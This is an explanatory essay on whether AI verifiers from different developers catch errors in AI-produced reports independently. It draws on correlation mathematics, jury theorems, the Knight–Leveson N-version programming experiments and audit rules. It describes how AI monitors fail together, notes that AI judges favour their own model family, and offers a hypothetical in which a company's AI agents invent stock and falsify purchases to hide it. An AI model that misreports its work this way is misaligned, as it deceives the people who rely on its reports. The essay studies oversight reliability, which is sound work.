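# Can AI models from different developers verify AI-produced reports independently, or are outside checks needed?

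## What is an AI verifier, and what makes one independent?

An AI verifier is a trained model that judges whether a report is true or sound. Organisations use verifiers because AI systems now produce code, accounts and analyses faster than people can read them. The report often comes from an AI system too, and the value of the verifier's approval then depends largely on how likely the two systems are to go wrong in the same places.

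Suppose two people own a small company that AI agents run. At the end of the quarter, the agents send the owners a report saying that the warehouse holds 4,000 pumps, the accounts show a profit, and the new pump motor passed its safety test. The owners have no time to read the invoices, so they paste the report into a model from another developer and ask whether it is true, and the model answers that it is.

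The evidence behind that answer differs for each claim. A model can check the accounts by adding purchases to opening stock, subtracting sales, and comparing the result with closing stock. But the figures would still agree if the agents had invented 500 pumps and raised the purchases to match, and the model has no access to the building where the pumps are kept. The safety test happened last month, and the only record of it in the report is the word "passed".

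The company's agents are the *reporter*, the AI system or AI-run organisation whose report somebody wants to check. The model the owners consulted is the AI verifier. Several verifiers from different developers would form a *mixed panel*. Three models from one developer that share a base model or training lineage belong to one *model family*, so they do not make a mixed panel.

An *anchor* is a check whose verdict does not come from a trained model. Examples are a surveyor who counts the pumps, a thermometer on the motor, the bank's own statement, and an ordinary program that adds up the ledger. An anchor can still be wrong, for instance if the surveyor takes a bribe or the thermometer is in the wrong spot.

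A verifier's *miss rate* is the share of false reports that it passes as true. If it passes 8 out of 100 false reports, its miss rate is 8%. The miss rate doesn't count true reports that the verifier wrongly flags, and it applies only to the kind of false report in the sample. For example, a verifier could catch nearly every arithmetic error and still pass most reports that list stock that doesn't exist.

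### Five meanings of independence

People call a verifier independent for at least five different reasons, and a verifier can meet some of them while failing the rest.

The simplest form of independence is separate ownership, where one company is responsible for the AI that writes the report and another for the AI that verifies it. Auditing law has long used this kind of separation. In *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, the blogger elmerdata cites the 2003 US rules that bar accountants from auditing books their own firm kept, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling nine kinds of other services to the same client. Separate ownership is appealing in large part because outsiders can check it using contracts and company registers.

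In a fresh session, the verifier has not seen the reporter's reasoning. A language model's output depends on the text already in its context, and a model that reviews a report in the conversation that produced it has every earlier justification for the report in that context. Opening a new session and pasting in only the report removes those justifications. A model can review its own work this way, so a fresh session does not require a second developer.

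Different evidence means that the verifier draws on something the reporter did not write or select. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives an example from its own data. An AI coding agent had transcribed the results of 360 review sessions into files. Song audited the files and found that 92% of the descriptions in one run appeared word for word in the script that had written them. Song could not confirm that they were genuine model output and dropped the run. A verifier that read only the descriptions would have had little evidence of the problem, because that evidence was in the script.

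Two verifiers are *statistically independent* if, once we know whether a report is true, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. Their errors are *correlated* if both are wrong about the same reports more often than we would expect from their separate error rates. To measure this correlation, someone has to run both verifiers on many reports whose truth is already known and compare their mistakes. It can't be determined from a contract or a system diagram.

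Lastly, a verifier may be independent in the sense that it has no motive to protect the model that wrote the report. Such motives are already a concern with human auditors. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* discussed a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko he expected that evaluators given a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticize, because the staff "become almost your friends". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

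The nearest counterpart in a model is a bias towards certain text. José Pombal, Ricardo Rei and André Martins, in work that elmerdata cites, found that models acting as judges favour output from their own family, which requires no intent. A verifier from another developer should avoid the part of this bias that is specific to a model family, unless that developer trained it on output from the first developer's models.

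AI models from different developers can easily make the same errors. Suppose the tax authority cut the yearly write-off on machinery from 25% to 20% this spring, and most web pages still show the old rate. The company's agents write £25,000 off a £100,000 machine. The owners' verifier comes from a rival developer, runs in a fresh session and has no stake in the company. But its developer trained it on largely the same web pages, so it also applies the 25% rate and approves the accounts. The outdated pages are a *common cause*, one factor that makes several systems fail together, and a third developer's model would probably repeat the mistake.

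A verifier from the reporter's own model family would have a good chance of catching the error if it were given the current tax table. It would share the reporter's developer and much of its training, but it would have evidence the reporter lacked. For this mistake, having the table matters more than coming from a different developer.

The tax example is invented, but researchers have measured the same pattern. Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families as judges and found that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. Starting from this result, elmerdata concludes that an evaluator can belong to a different company with different incentives and still make "the same errors on the same items".

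### Song's four dimensions

In October 2026, Song proposed one of the few explicit schemes for independence in AI review. The scheme uses four yes-or-no dimensions to describe the relation between the model that produces a piece of work (the generator) and the model that checks it (the reviewer).

| Dimension | Condition on the reviewer | Nearest of the five meanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Has no access to the conversation that produced the work | Fresh session |
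| Time | Reviews in a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds | Fresh session |
| Structure | Does not rank below the generator in a hierarchy | No motive to protect the reporter, in part |
| Model | Is a different model, typically from another developer | Different owner, usually |

Song states the context condition in terms of probability. An independent reviewer's findings follow P(findings | artifact), where the artifact is the finished work. If the reviewer has also seen G, the transcript of the conversation that generated the work, its findings follow P(findings | artifact, G), and anything in the transcript that led the generator into an error can also mislead the reviewer.

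The time condition is less intuitive. Song reported in an earlier preprint that repeated rounds raised false positives by 62% without finding more of the real errors. The structure condition came partly from a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director all ran on one model. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only agreed with them. Song now treats these earlier results as background and does not rely on their conclusions.

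Song cautions that meeting the model condition by choosing a different model "does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors", and that only experiments can show whether the errors overlap less. That seems right, because the four conditions describe how someone sets up a review, which may or may not lead to separate errors.

The largest gap in the scheme is that a reviewer can meet all four conditions without seeing any evidence beyond the report. Song adds a modifier called information restriction, but this gives the reviewer less information. The reviewer sees the finished work without the original request, and so has to judge the work on its own merits. This is reasonable for code and tutorials, which make up most of Song's test material, because many of their defects are visible in the work itself. It does not help a reviewer discover that the 500 pumps were invented.

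The scheme also covers only how a generator relates to its reviewer, not how the verifiers on a mixed panel relate to each other. Three verifiers could each satisfy every condition with respect to the generator and still share a blind spot with each other. The structure condition covers deference within a chain of models, but not who pays for the review or who picks the reviewer.

### Current practice and current rules

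People already use AI to check AI at work. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, describes a survey by the research firm GWI in which UK business leaders used one AI to fact-check another. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Song notes that OpenAI has released tools that build review by a second model into AI coding assistants. Even elmerdata, which writes about the weakness of such checks, uses Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to check the blog's claims against their sources, though a person then verifies the sources too.

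The most relevant rules cover a narrower kind of report, AI developers' statements about the safety of their own models. In Europe the main text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

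Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for a model already shown to be comparably safe and one for a company that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need technical expertise and must follow security protocols, and they get deep access, for example to a model's internal activations and its chains of thought. Elmerdata observes that the EU AI Act itself is weaker on this point, because Article 55 has the developer perform the evaluation.

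The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or firm with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions, with contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies in place. This definition covers ownership and much of motive, but not which AI models an evaluator may use. One could argue that an evaluator who grades a developer's model with a model from the same developer has an "operational" dependence, but that argument would not apply to an evaluator who uses a rival's model that makes the same mistakes.

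The American counterpart, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is less substantial. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it sets out four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

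None of the four layers sets any condition on which AI models auditors use, so an auditor could read a company's safety logs with any model on the market and still count as external. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also leaves open more basic questions: who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions unanswered.

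### Where people disagree

Song defends a modest version of the view that a verifier from another developer gives a real second opinion. Song argues that models from different developers find partly different errors, so anyone who wants to catch as many as possible should pair a same-model review with a review by another developer's model. This requires only that the second model catch a fair number of the errors the first one missed, not that the two be fully statistically independent. Song recommends such review as an addition to human review.

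Kohli is a good representative of the sceptics. According to elmerdata's account of the Apple work, the bottleneck is the correlation among the judges. Adding judges does not remove it, and cleverer ways of combining their votes barely help, so a larger panel cannot replace truly independent evaluation. The remedy, according to elmerdata, is a different kind of evidence, which comes from running the code, opening the citation and comparing the number with its source.

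The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Song also found that different models' errors overlap, and Kohli's nine judges were still worth more than one vote. Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Song counts how many more errors a second model finds, which matters to a programmer who will fix whatever turns up. The sceptics care about the errors that every model misses, which would hurt a bank that lends against 4,000 pumps.

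Elmerdata also takes a middle position, that independence should match the stakes. A model that suggests a better sentence needs almost no independent checking because the writer can immediately reject the suggestion, while a model that screens job applicants needs a lot because the people it wrongly rejects never find out. On this view, the owners of the pump company could let a verifier approve the product descriptions but send a surveyor to count the stock.

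It is hard to choose which reports should get an outside check, such as a surveyor counting pumps. Choosing by stakes is fairly safe, and the stakes are often clear in advance. Checking only the reports on which verifiers disagree would save money, but it would miss any false report that fools all of them.

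## How much protection is lost when two verifiers miss the same things?

Suppose the owners of the pump company consult two AI verifiers, A and B, and accept a report only if both pass it. A false report then gets through only if both verifiers miss it. How often this happens depends on their separate miss rates and on how far their misses overlap:

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

P(both miss) is the share of false reports that both verifiers pass, and m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of A and B. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses on false reports. It is 0 if the misses are statistically independent and 1 if A and B miss exactly the same reports.

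The formula follows from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. P(both miss) is then the average of A's score times B's score. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, m₁·m₂, plus the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)), hence the square root in the formula. Medical researchers use the same calculation for pairs of diagnostic tests. For example, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies it to blood and faecal tests for a disease of sheep.

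If two verifiers each miss 10% of false reports and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of false reports get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.4, that rises to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.6%.

Of 1,000 false reports, A passes 100. An independent B would catch 90 of those, but with a correlation of 0.4 it catches only 54, so 46 get through instead of 10. B still misses 10% of false reports overall, but it misses 46% of the ones A missed, which are the only ones the owners need B to catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in patients, where the second of two positively dependent tests is less sensitive among people whom the first test cleared.

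B's extra catches fall from 90 to 54, a loss of 40%, which equals ρ. Whenever two verifiers have equal miss rates, a correlation of ρ removes that fraction of the extra catches an independent second verifier would add. The number of false reports that get through can rise much more steeply, especially when the verifiers are good. Two verifiers that each miss 1% of false reports would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent, but with a correlation of 0.4 they miss about 0.41%, or about 41 times as many.

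Correlation has one benefit under this rule. The owners also lose time whenever either verifier flags a true report, and this happens less often when the verifiers' errors are correlated. Two verifiers that each wrongly flag 5% of true reports will together flag 9.75% if those errors are independent, but only about 7.9% if their correlation is 0.4. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off for medical tests. Ideally, the owners want verifiers that miss different false reports but wrongly flag the same true ones.

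### Why a weaker check can add more

Suppose the owners replace B with an anchor, a surveyor who counts the stock but assumes that sealed crates are full. The surveyor misses 30% of false stock reports, three times B's miss rate. If these misses are uncorrelated with A's, A and the surveyor both miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of false reports, which is less than the 4.6% that A and B both miss.

An uncorrelated anchor with miss rate a breaks even with B when 0.1 × a = 0.046, so a = 0.46. The anchor could therefore miss up to 46% of false reports and still do as well as B, because B misses 46% of the false reports that A has already missed.

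| Check added to A, which misses 10% | Its own miss rate | Correlation with A | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent AI verifier | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Similar AI verifier | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% |
| Stronger but similar AI verifier | 5% | 0.4 | 3.1% |
| Uncorrelated anchor | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Uncorrelated anchor at break-even | 46% | 0 | 4.6% |
| Slightly correlated anchor | 30% | 0.12 | 4.6% |

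A verifier that misses only 5% of false reports does slightly worse here than an uncorrelated anchor that misses 30%. The owners should therefore choose a second check by how many of A's misses it would catch, rather than by its overall accuracy.

As the last row of the table shows, a correlation of only 0.12 removes the surveyor's advantage over B. An anchor's errors may not be independent of a model's. The surveyor might work from a stock list that the company's agents wrote, or the fraud might be hard for anyone to spot. Engineers modelled this second problem decades ago for separately written programs. The surveyor also can't help with the safety test on the motor.

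Correlations are hard to compare when the miss rates differ. As Fanshawe and colleagues note, the error rates of two tests limit how strongly their results can be correlated. If A misses 10% and the surveyor misses 30%, the largest possible correlation is about 0.51, and at that value the surveyor misses everything A misses and adds no protection. If two verifiers had equal miss rates and the same correlation, the second would still keep about half its value. It's safer to look directly at the share of A's misses that the other check catches.

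### The effective number of votes

For larger panels, researchers often convert the correlation into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent verifiers that would carry as much information as the panel does:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Here k is the number of verifiers and ρ is now the average correlation between pairs. The formula comes from how much the fraction of the panel that gets a report wrong varies from one report to the next. In a large panel of independent verifiers, this fraction stays close to the average error rate. It varies more when the verifiers are correlated, because they tend to be right or wrong together. Correlation multiplies the variance of this fraction by 1 + (k−1)ρ, which makes it equal to the variance for a smaller independent panel.

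With a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, three verifiers are worth 1.67 independent votes, ten are worth 2.17 and a hundred are worth 2.46. As verifiers are added, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, here 2.5. Even weak correlation has a large effect on big panels. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources can be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

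This formula also produced the finding that nine judges are worth about two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, and 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) is about 2.2. That correlation covers every kind of wrong answer, but the joint miss formula needs the correlation on false reports alone, which could be higher or lower.

I would not use the effective number to predict how many false reports a panel will pass. It describes average information, and two panels with the same effective number can fail in very different ways. Suppose each of three verifiers misses 100 out of 1,000 false reports, and the misses of each pair have a correlation of 0.4, which means each pair shares 46 misses. Any such panel has 1.67 effective votes. In panel X, all three verifiers miss the same 46 reports. In panel Y, each pair shares a different 46, so at least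 one verifier catches every false report.

If the owners accept only reports that all three verifiers pass, panel X lets through 46 false reports and panel Y lets through none. If they go by majority vote, panel X still lets through 46, but panel Y lets through 138, more than a single verifier would.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar mismatch using the votes of ten real AI judges. They altered the reference answers in a set of 2,000 comparisons so that the errors clustered among judges with a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Altering 20% of the answers raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority decisions became less reliable. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together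 they outperformed every individual judge.

The effective number is even less informative about rare, severe failures, because it gives every report the same weight. Suppose 2 of the 1,000 false reports conceal a fraud large enough to bankrupt the company, and both verifiers miss them. These shared misses add only about 0.02 to the correlation.

### The common-cause floor

Suppose that 2% of false reports rest on forged bank statements that no AI verifier can tell from real ones. Every verifier misses these reports, so the joint miss rate is at least 2%, however many verifiers the owners consult.

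If each of three verifiers misses 10% of false reports overall, 2 percentage points of that come from the forgeries. The other 8 points come from the remaining 98% of false reports, on which each verifier misses 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. Even if the verifiers are fully independent on those reports, they jointly miss

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.05% of all false reports. Full independence would give 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the shared blind spot lets through about 20 times as many.

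The owners would get little warning of this from the correlation, which is only 0.18 between each pair in this example. At that correlation, a hundred verifiers would count as 5.2 effective votes. Five independent verifiers with a 10% miss rate would all miss 1 false report in 100,000, but the hundred verifiers would all miss 2,000 in 100,000.

A fourth AI verifier would lower the joint miss rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%. An outside check that missed 30% of false reports would lower it to about 0.6%, if it caught forgeries as often as other false reports. The bank's own record could catch forgeries that often, because the forger doesn't control it.

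Nobody knows the size of the blind spot in advance. *SoK* (2026), which covers economic infrastructure for AI agents, proves a related limit for majority votes. If each verifier has an error rate of e and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, some panels of every size will still be wrong at least ρ × e of the time. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, that is 4%. One such panel gives a single shared verdict on 40% of reports and judges the rest independently. Other panels with the same error rate and correlation could do better, but adding verifiers isn't enough to rule out an error rate of 4% or more.

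Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that a blind spot limits how reliable even unanimously approved reports can be. If half of all incoming reports are true and the verifiers pass every true one, a 2% blind spot limits the probability that an approved report is true to about 98%. Han also shows that later checks lose value even without an absolute blind spot, because the false reports that survive the early checks are the ones most likely to fool the later ones. In a simulated example with a 30% miss rate and a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% of the reports that passed five checks were false. Assuming independence would have given an estimate of 0.24%, about 20 times too low.

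More agreement can even make a conclusion less likely to be true. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in those line-ups witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%, and after a certain point each additional witness who agreed lowered it.

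This decline depends on how unreliable the witnesses are. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect only 52% of the time, so ten witnesses would all pick the suspect about once in 700 cases, and a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation. If AI verifiers pass nearly every true report, their agreement would stop adding evidence but would not cause much of a decline.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

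The hope that a large enough panel will get the right answer goes back to the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote among three is wrong 2.8% of the time, among five 0.9%, and among nine 0.09%.

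The independence assumption is the one that fails for AI verifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces such failures to common causes, which correlate votes even when the voters don't influence each other. The outdated tax pages are one such cause.

Applying the theorem separately to each state of the shared evidence probably doesn't repair it. When the web pages are out of date, the verifiers' remaining errors might well be independent, but each verifier is probably wrong more often than right. The theorem's assumption of competence then fails, and adding verifiers makes the panel more likely to approve the wrong tax rate.

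A later version of the theorem, by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for this. It assumes, roughly, that shared circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If shared evidence misleads the verifiers on 2% of reports and helps them on the rest, even an infinitely large panel will be wrong on 2%.

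Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell which reports both verifiers got wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. They also calculate that among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the majority in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. If a panel with that accuracy hardly ever splits, and the questions are not unusually easy, its members are probably making the same mistakes.

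## What happened when engineers relied on separately written programs?

Long before AI models checked each other's work, engineers tried to make systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program, so that their errors would be independent. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978, the teams work from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions on every input and uses the majority output. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm as long as the other two handle that input correctly.

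If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million. Supporters hoped using several versions would also save money on testing. Some argued that engineers could treat an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, without the expense of working out the right answer to each test case.

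### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In two early experiments, researchers took agreement between versions as proof of correctness, so they could easily have missed any error that the versions shared. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first experiment designed to test independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

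The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each version was given a different set of cases so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs. They compared the 241 values each version produced for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 coincident failures.

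Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If the versions had failed independently, the number of coincident failures would have had a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

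About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, since researchers had already found and fixed its ambiguities in an earlier experiment.

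Voting still helped a lot. The average three-version vote failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on about 1. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that reliability varied a lot around the average, and that some three-version votes were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

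### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Much of the criticism concerned the quality of the programming. Avižienis attributed the numbers to a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of these experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although the inputs may have been unusually hard. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would remove the shared faults, because testers are likely to overlook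 the same things as programmers.

The critics also cited a later UCLA study of six versions, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that a vote compares outputs rather than faults. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure data needed to test independence. A NASA-led team that included Kelly collected such data from 20 programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

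Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even though versions that fail in different ways will disagree, so the system won't act on a wrong answer. They replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is reasonable for an interceptor, but someone checking a report can often stop and investigate a disagreement. Still, Joseph's point helps little with AI verifiers that answer only "true" or "false", because two verifiers that wrongly pass the same report always agree.

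Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. They did not claim that their result would hold for every program, and neither they nor their critics had tested professional teams on large systems.

### Why separate teams fail together

One explanation Knight and Leveson considered was that some parts of any problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to a specification and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x, so a high θ means a hard input.

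Suppose two teams each produce a program at random from this population, with no contact between them. On a particular input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so E[θ]² is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. Whenever difficulty varies, the two programs will therefore fail together more often than E[θ]², even if their programmers worked in complete isolation from each other.

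Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input may be hard for programmers who use method A and easy for those who use method B, so each method has its own θ:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

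Suppose two inputs are equally common. Programs written with method A fail 2% of the time on the first input and 18% of the time on the second, and these rates are reversed for method B.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program, method A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| One program, method B | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Two method A programs both fail | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| A method A and a method B program both fail | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

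Every program fails 10% of the time on average, so two programs would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were independent. Two method A programs fail together 1.64% of the time. The extra 0.64 percentage points are the variance of θ, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07 in the joint miss formula. When the first program fails, the input is probably the hard one, which raises the chance that the second fails from 10% to 16.4%. With one program from each method, the covariance is −0.64 percentage points, so the joint failure rate falls to 0.36%.

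Majority voting can even increase failures on hard inputs, as in the example of the outdated tax rate. Suppose that 10% of inputs have a θ of 0.6 and the rest never cause failures. A single program fails 6% of the time, but a majority vote among three fails about 6.5% of the time.

In practice, nobody knows θ in advance. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson data, and found a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment. Using different methods is still likely to make a pair of programs more reliable if the methods are equally good on average. If one method is much worse, two programs written with the better one may be safer. When three programs decide by majority vote, mixing methods can reduce reliability even if the methods are equally good.

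### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Regulators had to set rules without knowing how often separately written programs would fail together. A nuclear reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, and a shared programming error could disable all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that such an error could also disable several layers of safety equipment at once.

The NRC's 1993 policy, SECY-93-087, required plant designers to assume that a common software failure could occur, rather than prove that their software was free of shared errors, and to analyse its effects in each type of accident. If the failure could disable a safety function, designers had to provide a different way to perform that function and document why the same failure was unlikely to affect it. This backup did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment as long as its quality was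 sufficient. The control room also needed displays and manual controls independent of the safety computers, so that operators could monitor the plant and start critical safety functions themselves.

This policy follows the same reasoning as adding a weaker but uncorrelated anchor to an AI verifier. Another NRC document groups backup strategies by how they differ from the main system. The first group uses fundamentally different technologies, such as analog and digital equipment, and the others use different approaches or architectures within one technology. A language model checked by a surveyor would belong in the first group, and two language models from rival developers would belong in the others because they share a technology.

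The NRC has since made the policy more flexible. In August 2022, its executive director for operations, Dorman (2022), asked the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* to let applicants use risk assessments to show how much backup they need, which in some cases could mean no separate automatic system. The NRC staff proposed to keep the existing route as well. The commissioners issued their decision in May 2023 as NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023), and Veil, the head of the reactor office, informed the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. The risk-based route presumably relies more on estimates of how likely a shared failure is, which are hard to make.

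Aircraft makers disagreed about whether to write separate programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The crew can still land safely using backup procedures. The A320, A330 and A340 also use separately written programs, but Airbus did not rely on this diversity to get the aircraft certified.

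Boeing decided against using separately written programs for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing thought keeping the programming teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every version that follows them will be wrong too. Both companies did use different types of processor in their redundant computers.

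The service record doesn't show which company was right. As of 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in a system with diverse software, but Littlewood and colleagues considered this only weak evidence that diversity helped. Such failures should be extremely rare anyway, since the usual target for civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

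### N-version programming with AI-written code

Cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming, because writing three versions costs about three times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment with multiple versions again.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each model to write one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

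| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |

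The AI-written programs failed less often than the students' programs, but voting improved them less. That improvement came largely from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the average of 131 for three-program votes.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

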